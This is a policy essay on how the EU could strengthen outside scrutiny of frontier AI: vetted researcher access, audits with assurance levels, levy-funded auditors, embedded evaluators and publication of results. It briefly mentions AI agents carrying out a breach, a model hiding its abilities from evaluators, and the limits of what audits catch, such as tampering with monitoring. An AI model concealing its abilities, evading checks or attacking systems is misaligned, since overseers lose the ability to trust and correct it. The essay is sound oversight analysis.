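The most serious objection is security, because a model without safeguards could help someone plan an attack, and each approved group adds accounts that a criminal could steal. But signatories to the Code already have to give some independent evaluators a version without safeguards after release, so they have accepted the risk in principle. The regulator could limit the riskiest access to groups that can work under secure conditions, and let others study bias or manipulation with the safeguards on.

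Delay may be harder to fix. If approval were as slow as it has been under the DSA, the provider might have replaced the model before the research began. The AI Office could instead approve research groups for two or three years at a time, then check each new experiment only for its risks.

Such a right would give outside researchers access and let them publish, and providers would no longer choose who scrutinises them. The researchers' competence would depend on how well the AI Office vets them, and nobody would have to act on their findings.

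### Audits with a stated level of assurance

A research group usually studies one question about a model, while an auditor can examine how the whole company makes decisions. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes regular audits in which outside experts verify a company's claims and compare what it does with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

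Brundage and his co-authors want auditors to examine companies as well as their models, because an auditor can be right about one part of a company and wrong about its overall risk. For example, the main chatbot may be well protected while an internal model has far fewer safeguards. Strong protection of the public interface also does little good if a thief can copy the weights from a poorly guarded server. In the Hugging Face breach, most of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model, which an audit of OpenAI's released models would not have covered.

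Each audit would have one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far readers can rely on its conclusions, not how safe the company is. An audit with a high AAL could establish with great confidence that a company's safeguards are poor.

| | AAL-1 (limited) | AAL-2 (moderate) | AAL-3 (high) | AAL-4 (very high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
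| Access to models | Queries, token probabilities, visible reasoning, filters on or off | Grey-box access to key systems, all safeguards removable | White-box access to all models | The same, plus tamper-evident records and checks of the hardware |
| Access to the company | Some documents and interviews | Safety documents, decision records, records of computing use, interviews across departments | Any system, process or decision | Several independent teams, unannounced inspections |
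| Can detect | Obvious gaps, abilities that standard tests reveal | Carelessness, selective use of test results | Most concealment | Deliberate deception, even small hidden training runs |
| Can miss | Intentional concealment | Hidden models, sophisticated fraud | Tampering with the monitoring itself | Entirely new ways to evade checks |
| Estimated cost | $300,000–$600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
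| Feasible, as forecast in January 2026 | Already | Early to mid-2026 | Possibly early 2027 | Possibly late 2027 |

The costs are loose estimates, and the forecasts for the two highest levels assumed that large investments would begin soon. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They count METR's first review of an Anthropic sabotage report among the earliest AAL-1 audits. At AAL-2, auditors would also rerun some of the company's own tests and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use. METR spent six days at OpenAI, much less than the months that AAL-2 takes.

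An audit's conclusions would hold only under listed conditions, such as a particular model version and set of safeguards, and would lapse if those changed. If a company refused access without good reason, the auditors would draw a negative conclusion.

The lack of agreed standards is a large obstacle. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds little stable scientific consensus in the field and notes that most AI risk management standards were written for narrower systems. Auditors therefore can't look up how wide a safety margin should be, but they don't need a consensus to check whether a company ran the tests it promised, or whether it moved a threshold after seeing the results. Audits could start with such factual questions and add judgements about quality as standards develop.

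Audits at AAL-2 or above would provide much of the access an outside check needs. Expertise would be scarce at first. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that specialised safety evaluation organisations employ only a few hundred people full-time. Several of its contributors work for such organisations, which would gain from a larger market. The auditor's report could support a decision by the company's board or the AI Office, but wouldn't compel one.

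### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

In other industries, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees can count as a threat to the firm's independence. An AI auditor with only five clients, all paying the same amount, would get 20% of its fees from each, so it would need other work to stay under such a limit.

Someone other than the audited company could pay for the audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists an industry levy, a fund run by a regulator, insurers, and businesses that use AI in high-stakes work as possible sources of money. It doesn't recommend one, because there is little evidence on how well they work, but it requires outside funding at AAL-3. Insurers have a strong interest in measuring risk accurately, though mainly for losses they would have to cover. They might care less about catastrophic losses that the policy excludes or that exceed its limit.

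Under a levy, every provider of a model with systemic risk would pay into a common fund. A public body would accredit auditors, assign one to each provider and pay them from the fund. The provider could object to an auditor with a conflict of interest, but couldn't pick a more lenient one. A levy of 0.01% of turnover would raise €5 million a year from a company with a turnover of €50 billion, enough for several audits at AAL-2. A start-up with a turnover of €20 million would pay €2,000.

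The EU already has a similar levy under the DSA, which charges the largest platforms an annual fee for their own supervision, capped at 0.05% of worldwide net income. In 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the first fee decisions for Meta and TikTok because the Commission had set the calculation method in the wrong type of legal act. The court didn't object to the fee itself, but an AI levy would need to avoid the same mistake.

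The best evidence for public assignment comes from environmental auditing in the Indian state of Gujarat. Esther Duflo and other economists randomly assigned auditors to industrial plants, paid them from a central pool and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported pollution more truthfully than those the plants chose and paid, and the plants they audited then polluted less. Because the experiment combined these changes, it doesn't show how much the assignment mattered by itself. Rechecking would also be harder for AI, because pollution is much easier to remeasure than the risk that a model helps someone build a weapon.

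A public body can make poor choices too. It might assign a team without the right expertise, or come under pressure from a government that wants its national AI company to succeed. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore proposes an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US board that oversees financial auditors. It would inspect audits and revoke accreditation, and more than one government could appoint its board members. Most of the influence over the board should come from outside AI companies and audit firms.

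*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), a press report, describes the companies' plan for a body modelled on FINRA, which regulates brokers in the United States. An industry body could probably start work sooner than a public one and pay experts well. But if the companies control its board or budget, auditors would still depend on the companies they audit, though as a group rather than individually.

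Having a public body assign and pay auditors mainly makes them more independent, and accreditation should help with their competence. Neither gives auditors a right to access a model, so a levy to fund audits would achieve little unless providers also had a duty to grant access.

### Evaluators inside the company

Most outside checks begin when a model is nearly finished, or later. An evaluator who works inside the company could see a model during training, attend meetings about bad results, and notice if staff stop testing early.

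Hungary wants a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts that could join companies' work during development and testing. The experts would assess risks and could intervene if necessary, even slowing or stopping the development of a model they considered dangerous (Bede, 2026, *Tanács Zoltán*). Hungary published an informal discussion paper in October 2026, and its science and technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, described the plan before a meeting of EU ministers on 1 December. His reported remarks didn't give the team's size or budget.

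Tanács argued that voluntary commitments by companies are not enough, and Anthropic's recent record supports him. According to Martino Lena, the company did not give the UK's AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release. A few days later, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed Anthropic to embedded third-party evaluators. The company could withdraw that commitment just as quickly. The EU has also had to wait for access, as the title of Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) indicates.

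Staffing would be a problem. If the EU placed three experts in each of eight companies, it would need 24 people. The AI Office's safety unit has just over 40, most of them with technical backgrounds according to Agence Europe. The EU could recruit elsewhere, but the companies and the national institutes are competing for the same specialists.

Evaluators who share an office with a company's staff for years may also start to see risks the way the staff do. Rotation and cooling-off periods, which the AI Office is considering, would help. Hungary's version adds another conflict of interest, because an EU team that had allowed a model to go ahead would have a reason to play down problems found later. A different part of the Commission should therefore handle any enforcement against the company.

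The power to stop development is the most far-reaching part of the plan and the hardest to put into practice. The EU can't send officials into a company's San Francisco office without the company's consent. It could make cooperation a condition for selling the model in the EU, but the company might then delay its European release or use the model only internally. A narrower power to delay an EU release while the AI Office examines a specific warning would be easier to enforce and to defend in court.

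Embedding gives evaluators better and earlier access than any other proposal. Under Hungary's version, their findings would also have consequences, which evaluators invited by a company can't impose. Neither version guarantees that the public learns anything, and both need strong rules to keep the evaluators independent.

### Publishing more of the results

Providers already write Model Reports for the AI Office, so publishing a fuller summary would take less work than any new test. They would mainly have to decide what to remove. A useful summary would include the details a reader needs to check a risk claim, such as the model version and how much access evaluators had, and state whether the provider relied on the exemption for similarly safe models.

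A company could write a public summary that misleads readers without stating anything false. To address this, *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that the auditor attest that the summary is fair. The board, senior executives and, in some cases, regulators would receive the full audit report. Other staff and relevant government bodies could get a lightly redacted version, and an arbitrator would settle disputes about redactions.

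Companies may object that publication would make their staff less candid. An engineer who expects journalists to read a document may leave out a doubt that the AI Office ought to know about. This is a good reason to publish a summary rather than the whole report. The AI Office can also ask for missing details in a formal information request, and a misleading answer can lead to a fine.

Publication doesn't give anyone access to the model or make the evaluator more independent. It can indirectly create some consequences, as when Anthropic changed a safeguard in Claude Fable 5 a day after a blogger drew attention to it. But that depends on someone noticing the problem and the company caring about the reaction.

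### How much evaluation is too much?

EU law requires public measures to be proportionate. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (February 2026), Mougan, Morlock and colleagues tried to work out what that means for tests of AI models. The European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026) presents their article as co-authored by the AI Office, but they wrote it in a personal capacity, so it isn't official policy.

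They apply three legal tests. An evaluation is suitable if it gives enough information about the risk. It should be realistic, sensitive to differences in ability, specific to the risk and scientifically rigorous. It is necessary if no other evaluation gives at least as much information with a lower burden. The burden includes money, staff time and intrusion into the company's systems. The evaluation is balanced if the burden doesn't clearly outweigh the information.

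One example of a risk to test for is a criminal using a model to find unknown flaws in open-source software. HonestCyberEval, a cheap test, shows the model the sections of code that contain planted flaws. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed in real conditions, but passing is weak evidence that it would. BountyBench is closer to how security experts work but takes more effort to set up. CyberGym covers more flaws and more kinds of flaws, but appears to be the most expensive of the three. A regulator could require the cheapest test first, and the others only if the result is unclear or worrying.

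The first test might be enough for a weak model, but it would reveal very little about the strongest ones, since Claude Mythos 5 can already reproduce most of the flaws in CyberGym. The argument for restraint therefore supports light checks for most models and demanding ones for the few at the frontier. Mougan and colleagues also give considerable weight to continued testing until evaluators are confident enough in their risk estimate, in line with the EU's precautionary principle.

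The same reasoning can limit access. A researcher who wanted a model's activations for a fairness study would probably fail the necessity test, because more queries to the model could answer the question. A researcher who suspected the model was hiding its abilities would have a much better case. But there is no common unit for weighing information against burden, and Mougan and colleagues accept that part of the decision is a value judgement, so a company and a campaign group could apply all three tests honestly and reach different answers.

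**Smaller providers.** Mougan and colleagues would weigh the burden against the provider's size and capacity. A $300,000 audit would cost a company with annual revenue of €20 million roughly 1.5% of that revenue. *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges that some start-ups might abandon a product rather than undergo even a basic audit.

Most small companies fall below the threshold for systemic risk, though. If a processor performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, reaching 10^25 operations takes about seven million processor-hours and costs about $14 million. A basic audit would add 2–4% to that, or less if the total included salaries and failed experiments. A levy based on turnover would reduce the burden further, but not the staff time an audit takes, so smaller providers should probably start at AAL-1 unless their models show signs of unusual danger.

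A company may face similar questions from its hired evaluators, the AI Office, the UK and US institutes, and eventually an auditor. More tests may follow. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the leaders of 21 countries and the Commission want mandatory testing of frontier AI. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a post on the OECD's website, argues that standardised evaluations would reduce costs for companies that operate in several regions. An auditor could accept another body's result if it covered the same model version and included enough detail to check.

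Some tests are worth repeating, however. Anthropic and the UK institute have both found errors in their own tests, and a team that relied on another's results would repeat such errors. Auditors should therefore rerun a sample of important tests, as they would at AAL-2, and accept the existing results for the rest.

Audits may end up only reassuring people. If companies need a good audit result, they will learn what auditors look for, and auditors may come to treat the audit as a checklist. Assurance levels show careful readers that a basic audit relies heavily on the company's word, but most people will probably hear only that the company "passed". The public summary should therefore state, next to its conclusion, what the audit could not have detected. Public assignment of auditors would make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient one, and an oversight body could have a second team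 repeat some audits. These measures won't help much if the audit standard itself is wrong, which is a strong reason to let researchers ask questions that aren't on the auditors' list.

### Who would get what

No single proposal meets all five conditions, but they can be combined. In this version, the AI Office supplies the consequences:

| | What they would get | On what terms |
|---|---|---|
| The public | A summary of each Model Report and audit, with results, uncertainty, evaluators, access and assurance level | At release for the Model Report and soon after each audit; an auditor attests that the summary is fair |
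| Vetted researchers | The released model, including the version with the fewest safeguards; token probabilities or activations if the question requires them | The AI Office approves them; the model stays on secure servers; they may publish after a short, fixed delay |
| Accredited auditors | All relevant models, including internal ones; full Framework and Model Report; decision records; interviews with staff | A public body assigns them and pays them from a levy; strict confidentiality and cooling-off periods |
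| The AI Office | Everything the auditors can see, their full reports, and notice of serious concerns before release | It must respond to serious findings by a deadline, with reasons, and publish a summary |

The AI Office's duty to respond matters most for accountability. Without it, an auditor could warn that a company had ignored its own risk tier, and the warning might stay in a confidential file. The duty would still let the Office decide not to act, but the Office would have to explain why.

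The table has no separate row for embedded evaluators because the assigned auditor could station some staff inside the company during training and before a major release. This would provide early access without creating a separate EU team. Governments that want the power to stop a model would still have to give that power to a public authority.

### Which changes need a new law?

The EU could make some of these changes within months, while others need the European Parliament and the member states to agree.

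| Route | What it could change | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office guidance | Standard terms for describing access; scores for evaluators; a template for public summaries; advice on when an upgrade counts as similarly safe | Can't create new duties |
| Revision of the Code | Fuller summaries; audits of risk management as well as models; cooling-off periods; deadlines and reasons when a provider turns down an evaluator; disclosure of important safety choices | Binds only companies that sign |
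| Change to the implementing regulation on evaluations | Stricter conflict-of-interest rules for appointed experts; minimum evaluation periods; probably published summaries of the Commission's evaluations | Covers only how the Commission uses its existing powers |
| Amendment to the Act | A researcher's right of access; compulsory audits for every provider; a levy; a legal safe harbour; power to stop development before release | Slow, and may reopen other parts of the Act |

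Guidance is the best place to start because it needs no negotiation with companies. The first guidance could set standard terms for describing access, since Charnock and colleagues' Access Levels already provide a draft.

The Code can do more, but companies might refuse to sign a stricter version. Article 56 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the Commission set common rules through an implementing act if it finds a code inadequate. The Commission has found the present Code adequate, so it would have to reverse that assessment first. The common rules could specify how providers meet their existing duties under Articles 53 and 55, but couldn't create a levy or give universities a new right.

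Current law allows part of Hungary's plan. The Commission can appoint experts to evaluate a model with the same access as the company's employees, and if the model is on the market, some of that work could take place on the company's premises. A permanent team with authority over models still in development would require amending the Act, because Article 2(8) excludes pre-release research and testing.

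An amendment can become law in under a year. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025, and it became law in July 2026. But that amendment postponed and simplified many duties, and an August 2026 deadline added pressure to agree. A proposal for a new levy and compulsory audits would probably meet much more resistance.

The AI Office's workshop on embedded evaluators takes place in January 2027. The Code should get its first full review by about summer 2027, since reviews are planned at least every two years. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the Commission must report by 2 August 2028 on whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources, and by 2 August 2029 on the Act as a whole. If supporters of a researcher's right or a levy wait for the 2028 report, either change is unlikely to take effect before 2029.
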